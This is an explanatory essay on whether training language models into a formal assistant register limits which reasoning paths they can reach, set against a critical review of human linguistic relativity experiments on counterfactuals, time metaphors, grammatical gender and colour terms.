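# Does training a language model into one assistant style limit the reasoning it can reach?

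## What it would mean for a style to limit reasoning

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it. Developers train these models further to answer in a formal, orderly, explanatory style. Some people suspect that this style also limits what the models can work out. The suspicion resembles linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that differences between languages cause differences in how their speakers think. Psychologists have tested that hypothesis for seventy years, with several well-known failures to replicate. Asking the same question about models first requires separating the wording of a piece of reasoning from its steps.

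Suppose 100 players enter a knockout tennis tournament. How many matches does it take to find a winner? One solution is to add up the matches in each round. In formal prose, this could be: "The first round comprises 50 matches and the second 25. With one player sitting out whenever the number is odd, the later rounds comprise 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 99." As a text message, it could be: "ok so 50 games, then 25, then 12 cos someone sits out, then 6, 3, 2, 1, so 99". The text message changes the vocabulary, grammar and layout but keeps every inference. A different solution can also be written in formal prose: "Each match eliminates exactly one player. The tournament must eliminate 99. It therefore comprises 99 matches." This is in the same style as the first version, but it doesn't use rounds or addition, and it works just as quickly for 10,000 players.

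A reasoning path is a sequence of inferential steps from a problem to an answer, however it is worded. The round-by-round count and the elimination argument are different paths. A style limits reasoning only if training a model to write in that style makes some paths harder for the model to reach.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token:

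P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A base model has had no training beyond this prediction task. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of a text to continue. Base models continued it, but models with assistant training tended to treat the passage as a problem, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, until given an added instruction to continue writing.

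Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Next comes preference training, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses and training makes that response more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass.

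SFT teaches wording and reasoning steps together because each example response contains both, and a preference between two responses can also depend on either. A checker that marks only the final answer doesn't reward wording, but it can still shift a model from one reasoning path to another. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the places in a text where reinforcement learning had greatly changed the next-token probabilities. With the DAPO training method, only about 5% of the new model's top choices at those places had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and with SimpleRL the share was nearly zero. At the level of individual tokens, this training therefore mostly promoted continuations that were already plausible.

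Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. The style of this visible reasoning, or chain of thought, need not match the style of the answer. A model might find the elimination argument in loose notes and then present it in formal prose. If developers had trained a style into the answer alone, it would not affect the reasoning that came before. A model that answers without any working can write its steps only in the answer, so the same style could matter more.

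### The assistant register, measured

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as legal prose or casual chat, with its own vocabulary, grammar and layout. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published what is now a standard list of 67 features for telling registers apart. Researchers now apply it to the assistant register, which is the way chat models write after post-training.

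In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, fiction, podcast transcripts and television scripts. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the result with what the human author had written next. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, and the passive without a named agent at roughly half the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs.

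Meta's Llama 3 allows a more telling comparison because it exists in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base versions used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions moved away from those rates, toward the same dense, noun-heavy prose as GPT-4o. Model size made little difference.

Newer studies found differences in the same direction. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models in five registers, giving them a description of the situation instead of a text to continue. Every model's writing differed from the human texts more than samples of human text differed from one another, and by a much wider margin in conversation than in how-to articles. Participial clauses and nominalizations were again more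 frequent than in human text almost everywhere, and including up to three human examples in the prompt helped only a little. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote on their own, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how the register changes across the training stages of ten open model lineages. It poses the same request in several varieties of English and measures how far the replies pick up the user's variety, on a scale where 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do and 0 means that they do not differ at all. For British spelling, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after preference training with DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. The preference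 stage also lowered the matching of informal wording in all ten lineages. The measured size of that drop depends on the set-up. Base OLMo-2 scored 0.413 on informal wording in the chat format, but only 0.023 in the main comparison.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that post-training is the source. Mahapatra compared four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found no statistically significant difference in how strongly they distorted 24 style markers. This is weak evidence of no difference, because average overuse rose in three of the four pairs, thirteenfold in one, and a comparison of 24 markers with very unequal frequencies can easily miss a real effect. Reinhart and colleagues' much larger paired corpus deserves more weight.

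The register also changes over time. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a benchmark from the startup Slashy, gave 18 recent models 112 everyday writing tasks. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people do. The models used between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the human emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages used for comparison had almost none. Mahapatra, who studied older models and a broader sample of human text, had found that models underused em dashes. The register is therefore better defined by its grammatical profile than by a list of telltale words or punctuation marks.

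The register also does not bind a model absolutely. Milička and colleagues found that most of their 16 models shifted toward informational, explicit prose, but some reproduced the original style very closely. In *Represented but misread* (2026), current models told to write like a private group chat produced messages that were less noun-heavy and more varied in vocabulary than students' real messages. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-2 after DPO produced features of African American English at 0.009 of their authentic rate by default, but at 0.567 of that rate when asked to reply in the user's variety. Training had made the features rare without removing the ability to write them. These results do not settle whether reasoning paths behave the same way, because retrieving an argument involves much more than retrieving a grammatical feature.

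### Whorf's claim, and what a testable version needs

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, building on the ideas of his mentor Edward Sapir, gave linguistic relativity its best-known form. "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* stresses that Whorf presented this as a principle already established by comparing languages, not as a hypothesis to be tested. He attributed the influence more to grammar than to vocabulary, to patterns that speakers follow without noticing and must follow to speak at all. The phrase "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis" comes from a paper by Harry Hoijer that does not quite state a hypothesis, published in 1954, thirteen years after Whorf's death.

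Later writers split the idea into a strong version, in which language determines thought, and a weak version, in which language influences thought. Julia Penn helped to popularise this split in 1972. Critics found the strong version implausible because it seems to imply that speakers of some languages cannot think certain thoughts. In its general form, the weak version claims so little that no evidence could conflict with it.

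In 2007, Steven Pinker listed five versions of the claim that language affects thought and called them banal. The first is that people learn much of what they know through reading and conversation. The second is that the framing of a sentence affects how people construe an event. The third is that a vocabulary reflects the things its speakers deal with. The fourth is that if "language" is used loosely to refer to meanings, then language is thought by definition. The fifth is that the name of a thing is one of the attributes people can think about.

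Most of these have obvious counterparts in language models, which get their knowledge from text and whose output changes with the framing of a prompt. Machine-learning authors borrow the weak version. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) describes language as guiding thought through schemas, or mental frameworks, and argues that different inputs activate different schemas in models. An idea this general is hard to deny, but it can't be tested without specifying a feature of language and the effect it should have.

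The Encyclopedia's schema for a testable hypothesis asks for exactly these, in two parts:

- Linguistic part: feature F is obligatory in language L1 but optional in language L2.
- Psychological part: speaking a language with obligatory feature F bears relation R to cognitive effect C.

Spanish, for example, requires speakers to choose between a familiar and a formal "you", and English does not. One might guess that using Spanish makes people more alert to social distance. A linguist could confirm the difference in grammar even if a psychologist refuted the effect on thought. The relation R can be anything from a slight correlation to strict determination, and the effect C may be lasting or easy to suppress. A good test must also rule out an effect that exists only while someone is preparing to speak, which the psychologist Dan Slobin calls thinking for speaking. According to the Encyclopedia,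 it is hard to name studies that meet all of its criteria.

Applying the schema to models changes two things. First, F is no longer obligatory in Whorf's sense, because a model can often write without a given feature of the assistant register when asked. The schema instead uses measurements of how often F appears by default and how often it still appears when the prompt asks for something else. Second, experiments are easier to control, because a laboratory can train two copies of one base model on the same content in different styles, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice in two languages.

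The claim about models also has two parts that need separate evidence, one about language and one about reasoning. A study that finds more nominalizations in a model's visible reasoning confirms only the first. To test the second, it has to measure something that a change of wording alone could not produce, such as which path the model takes or whether it solves the problem.

### Three claims about models

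The claim that assistant style limits reasoning has three versions of very different strength. The strong claim is that after style training, the model can no longer make some inferences, even with prompting, repeated sampling or light retraining. The difficulty claim is that the model can still make every inference, but some now take more attempts or tokens, or come with less accuracy. The default claim is only that the model now tries a different reasoning path first, and can take another with little extra difficulty when asked.

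A small calculation shows how the claims can look alike from outside. Many different texts express the same path, so the probability of the path is a sum over all of them. Grouped by style, it reads:

P(path) = sum over styles of P(style) × P(path | style)

Some invented numbers for the tournament problem illustrate the default claim. A base model writes formally half the time. It uses the elimination argument in 30% of its casual attempts and 5% of its formal ones, or 17.5% overall. Style training then raises the share of formal attempts to 95% and changes nothing else. The elimination argument drops to about 6% overall, and an observer might conclude that the model has become worse at finding it. But when asked for casual wording, the model still uses the argument in 30% of its attempts.

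Suppose instead that training also cut the casual rate from 30% to 3%. With the same request, finding the path now takes about ten times as many attempts. If asking for the elimination argument outright does not close the gap either, the cost claim holds. If the rate fell to one in a million under every prompt anyone tried, and a little retraining did not raise it, the strong claim would hold for practical purposes.

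| Claim | When the prompt asks for the path | Over many attempts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | It still does not appear | It does not appear | Any cheap recovery, including by light retraining |
| Cost | It appears less often, at greater length or with more errors than in a control model | It appears, but later than in the control | No gap from the control once the prompt asks for the path |
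| Default | It appears about as often and as accurately as in the control | Coverage is about the same as the control's | A gap that remains after the request |

In all three cases, the reasoning path may appear less often in ordinary use, so a drop in default behaviour cannot distinguish between them. At most, it shows that the path is suppressed, meaning rare but easy to bring back. Researchers can call a path lost only after trying and failing to bring it back.

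### Counting attempts

Repeated sampling is the plainest way to try. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of pass@k over a set of problems is the expected coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Since nobody knows p, it is tempting to put the observed success rate in its place. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer. Their estimator takes n samples, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes for each problem

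1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 200 samples of which one is correct, and k = 100, exactly half of the groups miss it, so the estimate is 0.5. The estimator is right on average over repeated experiments, and the shortcut is not. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per programming problem, and one of their example problems had a success probability of 0.005. Its true pass@100 is 39%, while the shortcut would give about 33% on average. Rare successes matter most to the argument about style, so a bias of that size could pass for a cost.

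Sampling temperature, which controls how far the sampler strays from the most probable tokens, also matters. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Researchers who compare models at only one low temperature could wrongly conclude that a model that usually follows one line of reasoning can't reach any others.

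The same formula covers reasoning paths if p is the probability that an attempt takes a given path. Estimating p then requires sorting the attempts by their steps, not just checking their answers. Both solutions to the tournament problem give 99, so a model that could no longer produce the elimination argument could still have a perfect pass@k.

A reasoning path with a 5% chance of appearing per attempt has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance falls to 6%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. In general, a path with a small probability p per attempt needs roughly 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. An experimenter who stopped at 64 attempts would nearly always report the 0.1% path as missing, even though the model can produce it.

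Taken literally, the strong claim is false for any model of this kind. The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore keeps some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. Sampling software can exclude the least probable tokens, but this doesn't change the model, and a user with access to the software can turn the setting off.

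A nonzero probability can still be very small. If training cuts the probability of each token in a 100-token solution by a tenth, that exact wording becomes almost 38,000 times less likely. The reasoning behind it becomes that much less likely only if its other wordings lose probability too.

Wu and colleagues use a probability threshold instead of asking only whether success is possible. They count a question as accessible to a model if the chance of a verified success, under a stated sampling procedure, exceeds a small number ε. The number of samples limits what a test can show. If 8,192 independent attempts all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success probability is below about 0.037%. A search of that size would have a 44% chance of missing a path that appears on average once in 10,000 attempts.

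So anyone who makes the strong claim has to set ε in advance, along with the prompts to try and the amount of retraining that counts as light. The choice of ε depends partly on who is using the model. If the model succeeds once in 3,000 attempts, a laboratory that can mark answers automatically can easily find a success, but a person who asks once almost certainly won't see one.

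## Human experiments that did not replicate

One dispute over failed replications in linguistic relativity research was about how people reason. In 1981 the psychologist Alfred Bloom argued that Chinese speakers find counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened if the facts had been different) harder than English speakers do because Chinese has no grammatical form reserved for it.

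### Counterfactuals in Chinese

English marks a counterfactual with its verbs. Someone who says "If it rained, plants grew" leaves open whether it rained, but "If it had rained, plants would have grown" implies that it did not. Chinese can use the same word for "if", *ruguo*, in both cases, and readers work out the difference from other words and from context. Bloom said that Chinese speakers did such reasoning "less directly, with a greater investment of cognitive effort", not that they were incapable of it. The equivalent claim about a model would be that training it into one assistant style makes some reasoning take more effort.

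*Language and counterfactual reasoning in Chinese, English and ChineseL1-EnglishL2 reasoners* (Bassetti, 2021) describes Bloom's most convincing test. Participants read a story about Bier, a fictional eighteenth-century philosopher who did not know Chinese. According to the story, if Bier had been able to read Chinese, he would have discovered that Chinese philosophers looked at the relationships between natural phenomena, been influenced by them, and created a new theory that influenced Western philosophy. Participants then chose which of these things, if any, had happened. Bloom counted "none of them" as correct. Of the American students, 97% gave this answer, compared with 63% of the Chinese students. Among Chinese adults who were not students, 46% gave it after reading the story in Chinese, and 86% of a subgroup gave it when they later read the story in English.

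Two problems weaken the comparison between languages, which otherwise looks like the best evidence because the readers' culture stayed the same while the language changed. Only people who knew English could take the English version, and they had already seen the story once.

Au (1983) found no evidence for Bloom's hypothesis in a series of replications reported in *Chinese and English counterfactuals*. Au and Liu, who published further experiments in 1985, both blamed Bloom's result on the content of the Bier story and the quality of its Chinese. Bloom replied that many of the new participants knew English well and that some had read a simplified story. His objection has merit because, according to Bassetti, none of the failed replications gave the same story to similar people. The replications did show that Chinese speakers do well with a clearer text, which counts against a general difficulty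 with counterfactuals but doesn't establish what caused the original gap.

Bloom's scoring was also faulty. If A would have led to B but A did not happen, we can't tell whether B happened, because something else could have caused it. For example, a missionary might have explained Chinese philosophy to Bier. Bloom marked that answer wrong, although it is more logical than the answer he marked right, so some of the Chinese students' "errors" may have been sound inferences.

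Other participants may have been unwilling to engage with the hypothetical questions. Lardiere (1992), in *On the linguistic shaping of thought*, found that speakers of Arabic, which does have a counterfactual marker, also resisted questions of this kind, and proposed a cultural explanation. Gentner and Yeh (2005), in *Reasoning Counterfactually in Chinese*, found that English speakers had an advantage only when readers needed context to detect that a statement was counterfactual. Chinese readers did better when the facts were common knowledge, as in a story that supposes antibiotics had never been discovered, than when they were not, as in a story about whether someone called Michael had gone out with his girlfriend. This suggests that Chinese readers had difficulty recognising counterfactuals rather than reasoning from them.

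### Whether Chinese lacks the markers

All of this takes for granted that Bloom was right about Chinese grammar. Feng and Yi (2006), in *What if Chinese had Linguistic Markers for Counterfactual Conditionals?*, checked. They defined a marker as a form that strongly predicts a counterfactual reading. The quantity to measure is therefore

P(counterfactual | marker)

and not P(marker | counterfactual), which an earlier study had estimated by collecting counterfactual sentences and looking for recurring forms. The two can be very different. If a phrase appears in only 1% of counterfactual sentences but never anywhere else, the second probability is 1% and the first is 100%.

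Feng and Yi had a native speaker collect sentences containing each candidate counterfactual marker, and two others judge whether each sentence was counterfactual. The judges agreed 86% of the time. They judged 91% of the sentences with *yaobushi* ("had it not been the case that") to be counterfactual, 92% of those with a phrase meaning "should have been", and 83% of those with *zao* ("early"), but only 21% of those with the aspect particle *le*, which marks an action as completed. The sentences were not a random sample of Chinese, and Feng and Yi had no figure for how common counterfactuals are overall.

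Feng and Yi then tested the markers on 30 students at Peking University, using sentences whose first half gave no clue to the second. Inserting *yaobushi*, *zao* or *le* made the students more likely to read a sentence as counterfactual, even though its content had not changed. So Chinese has ways of marking a counterfactual, but they found no single form as widely usable as the English one.

Jiang, in *Chinese and Counterfactual Reasoning*, sorts the psychologists who answered Bloom into those who rejected the premise about Chinese and those who accepted it but rejected the experiments. In a replication, equal performance by Chinese and English speakers is evidence against an effect of language if the premise is true, but it is little evidence either way if the premise is false, because the two languages then do not differ in the way the hypothesis needs. Jiang rejects the premise but recognises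 only *yaobushi* as an "if" word reserved for counterfactuals in modern Mandarin. A smaller difference between the languages therefore remains, and its effects are an open question.

### A later test of the Bier story

Bassetti reused the Bier story with Chinese speakers much like Bloom's participants. They were born by 1965 and had gone to school before English became a subject there. The comparison groups were older English speakers and younger speakers of both languages. Participants rated two of the story's consequences on a five-point scale from true to false, with "undecidable" in the middle, and explained their ratings, none of which counted as wrong.

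The story implies that nobody had yet translated Chinese works into European languages. 37% of the older Chinese participants rejected this premise, compared with 13% of the older English speakers. Bassetti excluded everyone who rejected it, which left 140 participants. Every group chose "false" most often, and it made up 73% of the English speakers' ratings and 64% of the Chinese speakers'. First language had no statistically significant effect overall (p = 0.069). "Undecidable", the logically correct answer, made up 14% of the Chinese speakers' ratings and 3% of the English speakers'.

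One difference did fit Bloom's prediction. The older Chinese speakers rated the last consequence in the chain as more probable than the other groups did. The younger Chinese speakers, who have the same native language, did not, so Bassetti thinks culture and schooling are the most likely explanation. But the younger group had studied English for years, which makes it hard to rule out language. The finding also depends on an interaction between three factors in groups of 27 to 41 people, and needs to be replicated.

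In a second experiment, 60 Chinese students read the story, half in Chinese and half in English. The language made no detectable difference to their ratings, whereas Bloom had reported a jump from 46% to 86%. However, their English teacher ran the test in class, and Chinese textbooks teach that an English counterfactual means the events did not happen. The students may have applied that rule in both languages.

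The explanations are more relevant than the answers to the question about models, because they give evidence of how the students reasoned. Students who read the story in English stated that the later consequences were false about twice as often as those who read it in Chinese. Bassetti interprets this as a difference in reasoning, but it could also be a difference in what people bother to write down. An inference that only one group makes would be clearer evidence of different reasoning. In the first experiment, 9% of the Chinese speakers proposed another way for Bier to learn about Chinese philosophy, and none of the English speakers did. But in the second, 13% of students tested in Chinese and 16% of those tested in English proposed one, so changing the language of the test did not remove the inference. If the difference between the nationalities is real, it seems to come from the Chinese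 readers' background, which could mean their culture, their education or a lasting effect of their first language.

### Vertical time in Mandarin

The second dispute is about metaphor. English speakers describe the future as ahead and the past as behind. Mandarin speakers have similar expressions, but they also describe earlier times as above later ones. The phrase for "last month" uses the word for "up", and "next month" uses the word for "down". In 2001 the psychologist Lera Boroditsky reported that this affects how Mandarin speakers think about time, even when answering questions in English.

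The experiment, as Kaplan describes it in *My language limits my thoughts*, relied on priming, the tendency to do a task faster just after doing something related. The participants, 26 English speakers and 20 Mandarin speakers, first judged the positions of objects in pictures. The objects were arranged either horizontally, such as one worm ahead of another, or vertically. Participants then judged whether a sentence about time, such as "March comes before April", was true. If people picture time as a vertical line, thinking about a vertical arrangement should speed up their answers.

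When the sentences used "before" or "after", English and Mandarin speakers both answered faster after horizontal pictures. When the sentences used "earlier" or "later", which have no spatial meaning, English speakers were faster after horizontal pictures and Mandarin speakers were faster after vertical ones. In another experiment with 25 Mandarin-English bilinguals, the advantage after vertical pictures was larger in those who had started learning English later in life.

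Boroditsky also taught some English speakers to talk about time vertically, with sentences such as "Monday is above Tuesday". After this training they showed the same pattern as the Mandarin speakers. Taken at face value, the result supports an influence of language but rules out a strong limit, because the English speakers could learn the other way of thinking from a short lesson despite a lifetime's habit. For a model, this would correspond to the default claim.

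January and Kako (2007), in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity*, reported six failed attempts to replicate Boroditsky's finding and concluded that her paper provided no support for Whorf. According to Tse and Altarriba (2008), in *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English*, all six experiments tested people who spoke only English. The results therefore undermine the claim that English speakers favour thinking of time as horizontal in this task, but they do not show how Mandarin speakers behave.

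Chen (2007), in *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?*, addressed the Chinese side and reported four more failed replications. Chen also estimated that horizontal metaphors for time are more common in Chinese than vertical ones. This weakens the prediction as well as the result, because if habits of speech shape habits of thought, Mandarin speakers should have more practice thinking about time horizontally. A defender could still argue that what matters is the contrast with English, which hardly uses vertical metaphors at all. That is reasonable, but it predicts a smaller effect than a complete reversal between the two groups.

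Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick responded in 2011 with a different task. Participants saw two pictures one after the other, for example of the same person at different ages, and pressed a key to say whether the second showed an earlier or later time. The position of the keys varied. Mandarin speakers answered faster when the "earlier" key was above the "later" key than when it was below, while English speakers showed no such difference. Both groups were faster when the "earlier" key was on the left.

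This is better evidence that the two groups differ, partly because the pictures contain no words. It does not support the 2001 experiment's result, since that experiment used another method and reported a larger contrast. It also does not show that language causes the difference. Chinese was traditionally written in columns running from top to bottom, so a reader could learn to place earlier things higher up without metaphors.

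### Grammatical gender

In languages such as Spanish and German, every noun has a grammatical gender. The word for "bridge" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, and the word for "apple" is the reverse. Psychologists have used such pairs to test whether grammar gives objects masculine or feminine associations.

Kaplan describes a 1993 experiment by Toshi Konishi in which forty speakers of each language rated 32 words on scales such as weak to strong and small to big. Many of the words had opposite genders in the two languages, so Konishi could separate the effect of gender from people's beliefs about the objects, which should be similar in both groups. In each language, speakers rated masculine nouns as stronger and bigger than feminine ones. The difference was statistically significant but was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

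Even this small effect may come from the words rather than the objects. Participants read the nouns, and the Spanish word for apple, *manzana*, ends in an *-a* that signals its gender. A picture of an apple might not have prompted the same association.

Later research supports that caution. In 2019, Samuel, Cole and Eacott reviewed 43 pieces of research on grammatical gender, with 5,895 participants in total. Support for an effect on thought depended heavily on the task, and much of it came from results that could be explained equally well in other ways. For instance, someone who has to assign a male or female voice to a fork has little else to go on and may choose the one that matches the noun's grammatical gender, which would show that they know the gender but not that it affects how they think about forks.

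Grammatical gender has a more robust effect when it tells the listener something about people. German masculine plurals such as *Musiker* ("musicians") can refer to men only or to a mixed group. In 2001, Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked German speakers to name favourite musicians and other well-known people, varying only the form of the noun in the question. People named fewer women when the question used the masculine than when it used the alternatives. Brohmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in several laboratories in German-speaking countries and found the same effect.

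This design avoids many of the problems with comparing languages. The participants share one language and are randomly assigned a wording, so culture and translation cannot explain the result. The design is also closer to a change of register than any comparison between Chinese and English. But the wording affects which examples come to mind first, and every participant can name a woman musician when asked for one. Some participants may also have understood the masculine form as a question about men, in which case they were answering a different question rather than thinking differently about the same one.

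### Faults that recur

Lucy (2014), in *Methodological approaches in the study of linguistic relativity*, asks for the same linguistic and psychological parts as the Encyclopedia's schema, plus evidence that makes competing explanations unlikely. The experiments above fell short in five ways that could also affect a study of models.

Bloom relied on an impression of Chinese grammar, and Boroditsky relied on the existence of vertical metaphors rather than on how often people use them. In both cases, researchers counted usage years later, and the counts weakened the premise. Researchers who study models can make the same mistake if they assume that the assistant register has a feature, such as avoiding tentative guesses, without measuring how often it occurs in the model they are testing.

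**Unequal materials.** A translation can have the same meaning as the original and still be harder to read. Translators of the Bier story differed even on the Chinese word for "if". Au used *jiaru*, but all but one of the translators Bassetti consulted chose *ruguo*. Bloom's own version was in a style suited to Hong Kong readers of the late 1970s. Bassetti also had to add "certainly" to both versions, because the Chinese verb in one sentence was closer to "could have" than to "would have". Rewriting a mathematics problem in casual English presents the same difficulty, since the new version may be vaguer as well as less formal.

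Chinese and American students differ in language, but also in schooling, experience of tests and willingness to reason from a premise they find implausible. Two chat models from different companies likewise differ in data, size and training methods as well as style. A gap between the models is therefore very weak evidence about which of these differences caused it.

**Tasks that invite a verbal answer.** People can use words silently even when a task doesn't require them, so a test meant to measure thought may measure language instead. English verbs tend to express the manner of a movement ("jump"), and Greek verbs its path ("enter"). In a 2002 experiment that Kaplan also describes, Papafragou, Massey and Gleitman asked speakers of both languages to describe drawings of people and animals in motion, and the descriptions differed as expected. Two days later, participants were shown drawings,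 some of them changed in manner or path, and had to say whether they had seen them before. The two groups remembered both kinds of detail about equally well. If the researchers had stopped at the descriptions, they could have mistaken a difference in speech for a difference in attention. Researchers who study a model's written reasoning could likewise mistake a difference in wording for a difference in thought.

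**Small samples.** Boroditsky's first experiment compared 26 people with 20. Suppose that each person's result is a single number, the advantage of vertical over horizontal pictures. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is then

√(1/26 + 1/20) ≈ 0.30

The observed difference would have to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 16% of the time, and the observed difference would then be at least twice the true one. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 175 people in each group.

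Small samples also make failed replications harder to interpret, because they lower the chance of detecting a real effect. Six independent replications of a real effect will all fail about once in 16,000 tries if each has an 80% chance of detecting it, but 35% of the time if each has a 16% chance.

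## Human effects that survived, and how they work

Some effects of language on thought have better support than the ones above, and they seem to arise in three ways. People silently put things into words while doing a task. They use the categories of their language to fill in what they can't see or remember clearly. They also use some words, especially number words, for tasks that are very hard without them.

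### Words used during the task

Slobin's idea of thinking for speaking starts from the fact that a sentence requires only some details. Spanish verbs, like Greek ones, tend to express the path of a movement, so Spanish speakers usually say the equivalent of "she entered the house" and add "running" only if it matters. An English speaker preparing to say "she ran into the house" has to attend to how she moved, but a Spanish speaker does not have to.

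Feinmann (2019), in *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain*, distinguishes this temporary effect from linguistic relativity proper, which would be a habit of mind that persists even when someone is not using language. People may also silently describe things to themselves because it helps with a task. Either the habit or the silent description could make speakers of different languages perform differently in a wordless experiment.

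Psychologists use verbal interference to test whether a difference between language groups depends on inner speech. Participants do the main task while repeating words or holding a string of digits in memory, which occupies their inner speech. If the difference disappears, it probably came from silently using words. Any second task is distracting, so a good experiment also includes a non-verbal one of about the same difficulty.

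Feinmann describes an experiment by Gennari and colleagues in which English and Spanish speakers judged which of two filmed movements was more like a third. Describing the films beforehand influenced their choices. When they did a verbal task at the same time, their language made no detectable difference. Feinmann's own experiment, which combined similarity ratings with verbal interference, also did not support a lasting effect of language.

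The best-known use of the method is an experiment on colour. Russian has no everyday word for all blues, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, showed people three blue squares, one above the other two, and asked which of the lower squares exactly matched the upper one. All three stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so the task needed very little memory. The non-matching square was sometimes in the same Russian category as the other two and sometimes in the other one.

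Participants did the task on its own, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the harder comparisons, in which the two blues were close in shade. The gain is how much faster people were when the colours lay on opposite sides of the boundary.

| Second task | Russian speakers, same category | Russian speakers, different categories | Gain for Russian speakers | Gain for English speakers |
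|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,288 | 1,164 | 124 | 14 |
| Grid pattern | 1,270 | 1,162 | 108 | 11 |
| Digits | 1,260 | 1,325 | −65 | 3 |

The Russian speakers had a clear advantage when the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary. This advantage disappeared when they rehearsed digits, but not when they remembered a grid. They had no advantage in any condition when the colours were further apart. Winawer and colleagues concluded that language was affecting the decision as people made it. If a lifetime of speaking Russian had permanently changed the visual system, rehearsing a few digits should not have removed the effect.

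When asked to sort the squares into light and dark blue, English speakers put the boundary in almost the same place as the Russian speakers did. This resembles the default claim about models, because both groups could make the distinction but only the Russian speakers used it without being asked.

When the Russian speakers had no second task, they were faster on colours from opposite sides of the boundary but also less accurate, at 87% compared with 93% for colours in the same category. This weakens the result, because they seem to have traded accuracy for speed. Winawer and colleagues argued from two further analyses that such a trade could not explain the difference between the language groups. But they analysed only 21 people per group, and several key comparisons were only just statistically significant.

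He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Language and Color Perception*, found the same pattern in speakers of Mongolian, which also has separate words for light and dark blue. Participants looked for the one odd patch in a ring of twelve. Mongolian speakers took 849 milliseconds when the odd patch was across the light-dark boundary from the others and 913 when it was not. Chinese speakers, who have one word for blue, took 852 and 838. Neither group showed any such advantage with greens, for which both languages have a single word. In another experiment with Mongolian speakers, a verbal task removed the advantage but a grid task did not. However, the verbal task used colour words, so it may have interfered with thinking about colour rather than with inner speech in general.

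### Disputes over the colour results

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task without the interference conditions. In Aberdeen, they tested 17 Russian speakers on 15 of the original 20 blues, with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. In Moscow, they tested 20 Russian speakers on darker versions of those 15 blues, with 30 trials for each pair. Neither group was reliably faster when the two colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary.

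Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original advantage came from the colours themselves. Two dark blues can be harder to tell apart than two light ones, even when the two pairs are equally far apart on a standard colour scale. The pairs within a category included the darkest blues, so people may have responded to them more slowly for reasons unrelated to language. The Russian speakers in 2007 were also slow overall, averaging 1,085 milliseconds compared with 734 in Aberdeen, and slow responders tend to show larger differences between easy and hard items.

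This could explain an advantage, but not why rehearsing digits removed it, since the Russian speakers saw the same colours in all three conditions. A better replication would have included the interference tasks. The Moscow experiment also tested the boundary between light blue and green, where many researchers have reported faster responses. Its main analysis found no reliable advantage there either, although the overall distribution of response times did differ. If the experiment could barely detect this familiar effect, its failure to detect the Russian one is weaker evidence against it.

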